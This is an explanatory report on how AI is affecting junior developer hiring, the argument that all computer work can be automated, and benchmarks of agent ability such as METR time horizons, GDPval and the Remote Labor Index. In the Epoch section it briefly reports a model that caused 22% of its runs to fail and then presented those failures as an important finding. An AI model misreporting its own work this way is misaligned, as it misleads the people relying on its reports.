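Suppose a feature takes a senior developer 8 hours at $100 an hour, or $800. A junior needs 12 hours at $40 an hour, plus 2 hours of the senior's time to explain the task and review the code, so delegating is cheaper at $680. AI then cuts the junior's time to 4 hours and the senior's to 3, but explanation and review still take 2 hours. The junior's version now costs $360, while the senior can do the job alone for $300. Although the junior's time fell by a slightly larger percentage, delegating now saves only 1 hour of the senior's time, down from 6, which is not enough to cover the junior's wages.

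*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) draws on interviews in South Korea with six experienced engineers and eight students or recent graduates about how AI had changed their work and training. The engineers consistently reported that AI now handled routine coding, initial debugging and documentation. One startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month.

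But an engineer at a large electronics company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, now with help from AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs protect junior work at large companies, while startups assign tasks based only on efficiency. This is only a hypothesis, because the study included just six engineers, recruited through the researchers' contacts. It also fits poorly with American evidence that junior hiring fell most at large companies.

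### Checking what AI produces

AI makes code easy to write, but someone still has to find the mistakes. One of the Korean engineers said that generating code takes very little effort, while verifying it takes a great deal. If checking takes up more of the job, people who can recognize bad code become more valuable.

In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil explained when they use AI. Their decision usually depended more on whether they could check the result than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One used AI only for things she already knew how to do. By that rule, a beginner can safely hand over less work than a senior can, even with the same tool.

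In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, which gives this explanation some quantitative support. But the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, which suggests that a developer may need only a few years of experience to use an agent well. This fits the payroll data, in which the shortfall is much smaller for workers in their late twenties than for those under 26.

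### Not hiring is easier than firing

Even a company that wanted to cut every level equally would probably see its junior ranks shrink first. Suppose it wants 20% fewer people at each level, without layoffs. If a third of its juniors quit or are promoted each year, a hiring freeze will reach the target in about seven months. If a tenth of its seniors leave each year, the same cut will take two years, or longer if the company keeps promoting juniors.

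Westby and colleagues add that editing a job advertisement is quicker and less disruptive than reorganizing a team, so hiring should change before headcount does. This pattern should be stronger where workers are hard to dismiss. The Bank of Korea, cited by Yu and Moon, argues that rigid wages and seniority practices in South Korea shift the burden of AI onto people entering the labor market.

In both the payroll data and the Copilot study, hiring fell but separations didn't rise, which is good evidence that companies adjust by hiring less rather than by laying people off. There are exceptions, such as the Korean founder, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California. But companies also cut hiring first when interest rates rise or sales fall. This makes young workers vulnerable to almost any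 shock, so the fall in hiring doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

### Where AI does the task and where it helps

How people use AI is better evidence of its role. If AI is replacing junior work, young people's employment should fall where users hand over whole tasks, but not where they use AI as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index's figures for automation and complementary use.

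For each age group, a single regression relates the change in each occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026 to its automation use, complementary use and overall Claude use. The estimates below are for an occupation one standard deviation above the average on each measure. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.

| Age | Automation use: difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Complementary use: difference in employment growth (percentage points) |
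|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

An occupation with one standard deviation more automation use employed about 10% fewer 22-to-25-year-olds than it otherwise would have, while complementary use had no such effect. The estimated effect of automation shrinks steadily with age. Using Claude conversations from September 2025 to April 2026, which include business use, the estimated fall for the youngest group is 8.4 points, and the estimate for complementary use is still close to zero.

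This is the most direct evidence in the payroll study that AI is replacing junior work, but it is only a correlation. The regression doesn't control for education, although doing so halved the study's main gap. The labels come from one company's users, who are not necessarily the employers that stopped hiring. Because an occupation has the same automation score for workers of every age, the estimates can't show whether AI took over the juniors' own tasks or reduced the need for staff in general and companies responded by hiring fewer beginners.

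### What changed in job advertisements

Job advertisements can show whether employers want fewer juniors or have changed what they require of juniors. Westby and colleagues used Lightcast's data on US online job advertisements, which include about 5.7 million for software developers between January 2019 and March 2025. They classed a job as junior if it required three years of experience or less and as senior if it required four or more. The number of junior advertisements fell 14 to 15% relative to senior ones from the year before ChatGPT's release to the year after.

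Comparing this shift with the one in other computer and mathematical occupations gave a similar fall, of 11 to 13%. Mechanical engineers, whose work is technical but less exposed to AI, showed no clear break. The fall was about 20% at the biggest employers and 13% elsewhere.

Part of the fall may come from tougher requirements. If a company still advertises for a "software engineer" but asks for four years of experience instead of three, the job moves from the junior group to the senior one, though the number of jobs stays the same. Westby and colleagues divide the rise in average required experience, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later, between lost jobs and tougher requirements, but they don't do this for the 14 to 15% fall.

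If employers had changed only the mix of job titles, the average experience requirement would have risen by 0.01 years, compared with 0.35 years if they had changed only the experience required for each title. Almost all of the four-month increase therefore came from employers asking for more experience under the same titles.

Other figures in the study make the decline in junior jobs less certain. Between October 2022 and October 2023, the share of developer advertisements asking for three years of experience or less fell from 20.2% to 14.5%. The share asking for four years or more rose by only 1.3 percentage points, while the share with no stated requirement rose by 4.3 points. The main analysis leaves out advertisements with no stated requirement, some of which may be open to beginners. The researchers report similar results when they predict the missing requirements from the rest of the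 advertisement, which partly addresses this concern.

Employers also have reasons other than AI to ask for more experience. Earlier research by Modestino and others found that employers tend to raise their requirements when they have plenty of applicants, and developer hiring slumped in 2023. Across all the industries in the study, advertisements for juniors started to fall relative to those for seniors in mid-2022. They dropped further almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, before many companies could have reorganized their work around it.

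AI skills may not protect students entering the job market. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of advertised junior developer jobs asking for AI or machine learning skills fell by nearly half, from 1,915 a month to 1,029, while the number of senior ones fell by only 9%. Westby and colleagues argue that employers now look for problem solving, communication and attention to detail in juniors instead. Their evidence is thin, because they measure the largest shift, toward interpersonal communication, against a trend line that had fallen to zero.

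Wang and colleagues found that employers across the economy were changing both the kinds of job they advertised and the tasks within them. The average AI exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, the shift toward less exposed kinds of job accounted for about 52% of the decline, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5%. For senior positions, the shift in kinds of job accounted for 71%, but for junior positions both changes mattered. Graduates may therefore face fewer openings in some fields and different work in the jobs that remain.

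### Juniors at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a single company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that juniors make up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than they used to. That share has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to figures from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

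Anthropic has clearly shifted its hiring toward experienced people, but it may not employ fewer juniors than before, because Token Runner notes that the company tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. If hiring tripled too, 9% of hires now would be the same number of people as 27% before.

According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in April 2026 that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Hiring managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise, than they did before. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more people with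 long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

The company has an interest in this account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the report, which came out shortly before an expected share listing. The company is also growing fast and can attract almost anyone, so it might prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, junior job postings fell especially sharply after December 2025, when agents were taking on much more of the company's work. By August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked.

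Other companies, such as the small, fast-growing firms in Ramp's payment data that spent heavily on AI, have hired more entry-level staff. When a company grows, its total work can increase enough to offset juniors' smaller share of it, which may also be happening at Anthropic.

### Who trains the next seniors?

Most senior developers learned on the job as juniors. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may run short of experienced developers later, but no single company has much reason to prevent this.

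Suppose a junior takes two years to train, costs $90,000 a year, and used to do routine work worth the same amount, so the training cost the company nothing overall. If AI reduces the value of that work to $60,000 a year, the company loses $60,000 over the two years. If the trained developer then brings in $20,000 a year more than he or she costs, the company has to keep that person for three years to break even. If half of its trainees leave as soon as they are trained, the others have to stay for six. A rival can avoid this expense by hiring developers trained elsewhere at slightly higher pay, but if every company does this, there will eventually be too few trained developers to hire.

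Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite theoretical papers by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo on how this could begin when AI automates the easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners. One startup founder in the Korean interviews had let his juniors go, though he had started out as a part-time developer himself, writing simple code to order and debugging it every day. He called the question of who would become the next senior a serious problem that nobody knew how to solve.

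Some of the damage may happen before people look for a job. The Korean students felt unable to avoid AI in their courses because classmates used it to get nearly perfect scores. One student earned the same grade in two courses, but felt that in one of them he had mainly become better at using GPT. Bastos and Ribeiro see a similar problem in Brazil, where juniors believe employers want critical judgment, but using AI for their work makes that judgment harder to develop. Experienced people have this concern too. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing deeper technical skills or the ability to supervise AI.

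These are people's impressions of their own learning, and none of the studies shows that a shortage of seniors has begun. Several things could prevent one. Juniors could accept lower pay in exchange for training, though starting salaries in the payroll data show no sign of this, and rent and student loans limit how little they can accept. A shortage would also raise senior pay, which would reward companies that had kept their trainees, but only years after they had paid for the training. AI might also learn to do senior work before a shortage arrives. Companies that expect this have even less reason to train juniors now, and they will be short of seniors if they are wrong.

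Some employers still create tasks for beginners. At one mid-sized Korean company, a newcomer's first task is to fix something as small as a missing period and take the change through review and release. Later tasks are larger, until the newcomer has to find and solve a problem without instructions. Yu and Moon compare this with aviation, where the US regulator urges airlines to let pilots keep practicing manual flying, and with nuclear power, where operators must regularly train on simulators. But those measures maintain the skills of people who already have jobs. A software company that trains beginners pays for work it could get more cheaply from AI, and may then lose them.

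## What is the argument that every job done at a computer can be automated?

If AI learns to do senior work too, companies that stopped training beginners won't need the people they didn't train. Several people who build AI or invest in it expect this, and not only in software. Their argument is fairly strong for jobs like junior web development, where most instructions come in writing and mistakes are easy to undo. It is much weaker where a law or a customer requires a particular person to take responsibility for the result. Also, probably fewer jobs are done entirely through a computer than can be done from home.

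### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He expected that by 2027 AI would become "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could hire like a remote employee, with its own account and a manager to message. As Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the forecast assumes that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which combines to a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner adds further gains from giving models abilities they lack as workers, such as absorbing a job's background, reasoning for longer and using a computer. This arithmetic estimates how fast effective computing power grows, but not how much of it a given job requires. He now runs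 a hedge fund that invests in AI companies, according to the *Leopold Aschenbrenner* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup launched in April 2025, said they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy", beginning with office work. They build simulated workplaces where AI companies can train agents, and they put the potential market at roughly $18 trillion a year, the total that US workers earn. But that same month, two of them told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to replace remote workers was probably still decades away. It is therefore possible to believe that all computer work can be automated without expecting it to happen soon.

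Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most widely quoted forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called AI "a general labor substitute for humans" and said it would also be good at the new jobs that usually appear when old ones go. He accepted that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

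Amodei's emphasis has since shifted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports that by May 2026 Amodei was describing a world in which AI does 90% of a job and people expand the other 10%. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and that he gives these warnings so that governments and companies can prevent it. That month, Anthropic acknowledged in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that it could not put a number on the displacement. By September it had published scenarios with three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) took the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* from these scenarios, which had a four-year horizon.

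Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set the shortest deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that for white-collar work done "sitting down at a computer", such as law, accounting and marketing, "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Microsoft sells the AI assistant Copilot and, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* reports that in June Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks". He did say that, and automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs, but an accountant could reasonably have read the original forecast as a threat to their job.

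Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company and invests in AI startups, made the broadest version of the claim. In the essay *Something Big Is Happening*, also from February 2026, he argued that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term. He based this mainly on his own experience of no longer needing to do the technical part of his job.

All of these people gain if customers or investors believe that AI can do most office work. Amodei told Axios that it was "a very strange set of dynamics" to warn about a product while building it, and he proposed a tax on AI companies that would cost his own company money. The softer statements may also be self-serving, since a company that sells to employers has reason not to frighten their workers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has softened his position too, saying in May 2026 that he had expected a bigger effect on entry-level office jobs, according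 to Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*. The same article says Amodei predicted the possible end of all white-collar jobs, but his forecast was for half of the entry-level ones.

### Five premises

To get from these forecasts to the conclusion that AI will replace the people in a given job, one needs five premises:

1. The job's inputs and outputs all pass through a computer.
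2. An AI agent can receive the same inputs and take the same actions.
3. It will do the job as well as a person.
4. It will cost less, including the cost of supervising it.
5. Employers and the law will allow the replacement.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If each held for 90% of office jobs, and the failures were independent, all five would hold for only 59% of them (0.9⁵). In practice the failures overlap, which would raise that figure, but a single exception would still disprove a claim about every job.

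Amodei's argument mostly supports the third premise. He thinks that, unlike earlier machines, AI covers nearly the whole range of human thinking, so a displaced paralegal can't simply move into consulting. Lichtenberg reports a more modest finding about the present from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics: no occupation in the O\*NET database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how well and how cheaply agents finish real work, which researchers can test directly. The other three depend more on how jobs are organized.

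### Remote work is not the same as computer work

The usual starting point for counting computer jobs is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Using O\*NET's surveys of workers, they ruled out occupations in which people typically worked outdoors every day, hardly used email, or relied heavily on vehicles or machinery, and counted the rest as possible from home.

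This method finds jobs without an obvious physical obstacle, which is a weaker condition than premise 1 requires. Nearly all teaching jobs passed. Teachers did work by video in 2020, but parents of seven-year-olds also rely on the school to keep their children safe during the day. People who work from home may still need to do physical tasks, such as testing an app on an old phone, opening a letter from the tax office, or taking a train to calm down an angry client. An occupation can pass Dingel and Neiman's test even if its workers need to do such things once a month.

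The share of workers who actually work mostly from home is much smaller, at 13.8% in 2023, according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. But that figure leaves out the many people who commute to an office and spend the whole day at a screen. Dingel and Neiman may also have excluded some jobs done through a computer, because they ruled out occupations in which working directly with the public is very important, and some of that work happens by chat. Terminal-based jobs probably make up well below 37% of all jobs, though they could still account for a large part of the country's wages.

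Outsiders may also underestimate what office workers do when they aren't producing documents. The columnist Sarah O'Connor makes this criticism of Suleyman in The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026). Project managers spend much of their day getting people to agree. Meetings can happen on video, so they don't contradict premise 1, but they make premise 2 harder to satisfy.

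### What an agent can't look up

In a narrow sense, premise 2 is already close to true. Agents can use a browser, run programs, read shared files and reply to messages. Some companies won't give an agent the passwords they would give a new employee, but that is a matter of policy.

Unrecorded knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the sales director rejects every web page that leaves out the company's old slogan because of an argument three years ago, and no file mentions this. A new employee won't know at first, but she will hear about it at lunch, or make the mistake once and remember. Someone has to tell an agent, and the agent needs a memory that lasts from one assignment to the next.

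In an interview quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep what he calls interstitial tasks, which nobody has specified, such as working out what needs doing next. He argues that we won't want to leave these to AI because of "unknown unknowns". In an earlier remark quoted by Willison, he said that the radiology profession was still growing, though he knew of no individual task at which radiologists beat AI. That suggests employers pay for something that a list of tasks leaves out.

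Amodei replies that gaps in AI's abilities don't last. Developers collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them, which is how image generators stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. This works when many users run into the same weakness and someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. It works less well for the slogan, which matters at one company and isn't in any training set.

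But companies can start writing such things down, and many already record their meetings. As David Deming argued about remote work, putting office work in writing also makes it readable by machines. Premise 2 is therefore likely to become true first at companies that already do most of their work in writing. Employees can slow this down somewhat, because those who suspect the records will help replace them have little reason to keep good ones.

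### Licenses, liability and customers

The law bars software from practicing some professions. In most courts, for example, only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else. About a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, but many of them, such as nurses and electricians, don't work mainly at a computer.

Licensing also tends to protect the senior professionals who sign work much more than the beginners who prepare it. A law partner can have AI draft a contract that two junior associates would once have drafted, and no rule on legal practice requires the firm to hire them. Most US states require would-be accountants to gain supervised experience before they get a license, but they don't require firms to provide it.

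Where the law does allow AI to do the work, someone is still liable for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, though the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes too, so liability alone is no reason to prefer a person. But an employee can explain afterwards what happened, and has a career to lose. These advantages matter much more when a mistake could bankrupt the company than when it costs a few hundred dollars.

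Customers may want a person even when nobody requires one. Amodei doubts that this will save many jobs. He notes that AI is already common in customer service, and that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Both anecdotes could be typical, since people may be content with a machine until something goes badly wrong.

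Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, which is why his forecast for entry-level jobs extends to five years even though he expects AI to be capable of most jobs sooner. He argues that if established companies are too slow, startups with few employees will take their customers. This is a good answer to delays caused by habit and bureaucracy but a poor one to those caused by licensing, because startups need licenses too.

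### A junior web developer and an auditor

For example, a junior developer at a small agency that builds websites for restaurants might hear from a client that the booking form doesn't work on phones. The developer reads the complaint, finds the fault in the code, fixes it and sends a message to say so. Everything passes through a computer, and an agent can read the same complaint and edit the same files. It may not know that this client hates pop-ups, but somebody can tell it. No license is involved, the client may never have met the developer, and the agency can undo a bad change in minutes. Premises 1, 2 and 5 more or less hold, so the job depends on whether the agent does good work and whether checking that work costs less than the developer's salary.

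An accountant leading the audit of a publicly traded manufacturer works with ledgers and contracts stored on a computer, and an agent could read every transaction where a human team would check a sample. But under US auditing standards, auditors are generally expected to watch the company count its inventory if the inventory is large enough to matter. They also have to question managers about fraud, which partly involves noticing who seems uncomfortable.

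Premise 5 fails outright for this accountant. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only a registered accounting firm may issue the audit report for a listed company, and the firm has to disclose which partner was in charge. Regulators can fine that partner or ban them from the work. Investors trust the report partly because the partner has so much to lose by getting it wrong. Even a better AI model couldn't legally issue the report unless Congress changed the law.

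The rest of the audit team is more exposed. Suppose the audit takes 2,000 hours, of which the partner works 100. If AI halves the other 1,900, the firm needs 950 fewer staff hours, while the partner's job doesn't change. Whether the staff lose their jobs then depends on how many more audits or other services the firm can sell. Official statistics count both the partner and the staff as accountants and auditors.

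### Why software came first

Programmers have published an enormous amount of their work, including their corrections and the questions they asked each other, and language models learned from it. Auditors' working papers, by contrast, are confidential, and much of what a manager does leaves no written record.

Software is also easy to check, because a developer can write a test that runs a piece of code and shows within seconds whether it gives the right result. AI companies use such tests in training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. There is no such test for a marketing plan, and a company might wait a year for sales figures and still not know whether the plan caused them. Passing tests doesn't guarantee that code is good, but it is a far better measure of quality than most professions have.

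Finally, the people who make AI models are programmers. They use each model every day, so they see where it fails and can fix it. Amodei wrote that within two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic.

He now sees the same progress beginning in other white-collar work. Peake (2026), in *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who's Next*, also expects other occupations to follow programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, draw the opposite conclusion from software. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, they argue that AI has not caused mass layoffs even in a field with "very few regulatory barriers", so most other professions are probably safer still.

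Narayanan and Kapoor are right about layoffs, but the payroll records and the Copilot study both show that companies hired fewer beginners without dismissing more people. Regulation does little to stop that, so a profession can be well protected against layoffs while becoming harder for newcomers to enter.

How well software predicts the path of other occupations depends on which of its advantages they share. Some work is easy to check, such as a tax return with a correct answer or a set of accounts that has to balance. Companies like Mechanize are trying to build artificial tests for work that lacks them. The daily attention that programmers give to their own tools would be harder to reproduce. Work with checkable results therefore seems likely to follow software's path, though probably more slowly. Software looks like a poor guide to work whose value depends on trust or on a signature.

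The gap among young workers in the ADP employment records also exists outside computer occupations, so software doesn't appear to be a complete exception. If AI explains much of that gap, it is already affecting beginners in other office jobs. McCrory, however, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude is often used to automate. Both can be true, because unemployment figures by occupation miss graduates who never get a first job.

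## How much paid computer work can AI agents complete today?

The best AI agents can now finish many well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. They do much worse on whole projects for paying clients, where the top model produced acceptable work only 16% of the time in July 2026. Developers who use AI at work produce noticeably more code, but somebody still has to check it. These results bear on the third and fourth premises of the automation argument, that AI will do a job as well as a person and that it will do so for less money.

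### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is likely to complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Professionals with about five years' experience do each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

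chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the agent completes 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because models had become too capable for the old one. Only 31 of the 228 older tasks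 took people eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

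The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

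### Why success on test tasks differs from doing a job

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail half its attempts at tasks of that length, so a company can't give it three days of work and expect to get it back finished. The failures also aren't spread evenly across tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer often wouldn't know beforehand which kind of task it was handing over.

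METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the projects, so METR compares a model with a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might do the same work in far less time. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

AI may improve faster on tasks that are easy to check, because they are easier to train on and score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has recently sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but notes that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify. When METR extended its method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it found similar growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across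 all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are specialized tasks, but many office jobs involve deciding what is worth doing and whether an argument is sound.

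Records from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate for the same model was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

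Those figures probably understate the agents' ability. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a broader index, which adds error, and some of the real requests may have been impossible for anyone. But METR's own findings about messy work point in the same direction, and the gap is more than thirtyfold, so some gap would remain even if the estimates were far off.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

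Two other tests use work that people have been paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has models produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations like those that professionals make. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

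| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, including animation, architecture and web apps |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | At least 25 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the size of the freelance test, and Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives the launch score. The July score comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. OpenAI published the GDPval scores.

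The type of work is probably the main reason for the gap between 83% and 16%. Different models don't explain it, because GPT-5.5, the successor to the model that scored 83% on GDPval, scored only 6.3% on the freelance projects. GDPval's tasks mostly end in text, tables or slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or a working game, and the agent has to notice that a wall is in the wrong place or that the sound is out of sync with the picture.

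Freelance projects are also longer and contain several parts, and a mistake in any part can make the whole project unacceptable. If a project has six parts and an agent gets each right 75% of the time, it delivers an acceptable project only 18% of the time (0.75⁶). In the first round of freelance tests, poor quality was the most common problem, but more than a third of the failures involved incomplete or malformed files.

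For most office jobs, 16% is probably too low, because animation and architectural drawing make up little of the paid work done on computers. But 83% is too high. GDPval supplies the background files and a clear request, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. A model's work may also be rated worse because it contains a mistake that would lose the company a client, which is more serious than doing the job less well than a colleague.

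Neither test covers a client who changes the brief halfway through, or the many small requests that arrive during a larger task. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that progress on these tests should correlate with real usefulness, but that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a digital profession from start to finish.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own, narrower test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November 2026 despite doing badly at software engineering. A test like this is better for choosing a model than for estimating how much of the country's office work AI could do.

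### One employer's own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A human employee who handed in any of that work would have had to revise it or start again. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which someone who read only its report might have believed.

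An AI that scores 65% may do less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it misses can be the difficult ones. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once models can do it, its average score can stay below 100% even as AI automates more of the original work.

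The results are similar for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test was small, Epoch is an unusual employer, and the research and design tasks involve more judgment than many junior jobs. Still, of these tests, it is the closest to a trial period at a job.

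### Operating ordinary software

Many companies do their work in programs built for people, so an agent may have to read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld, a 2024 test by Xie and colleagues, has 369 tasks in browsers, spreadsheets, image editors and other common software. A script then checks whether the right file or setting has changed. Computer science students who didn't know the programs completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test.

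Agents can therefore operate common software about as well as a capable newcomer. But the students typically needed only about two minutes per task, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could process invoices all afternoon. The test also leaves out many of the difficulties of office software, such as logins that expire halfway through a task and payments that can't be reversed.

### What happened when a company tried to double its output

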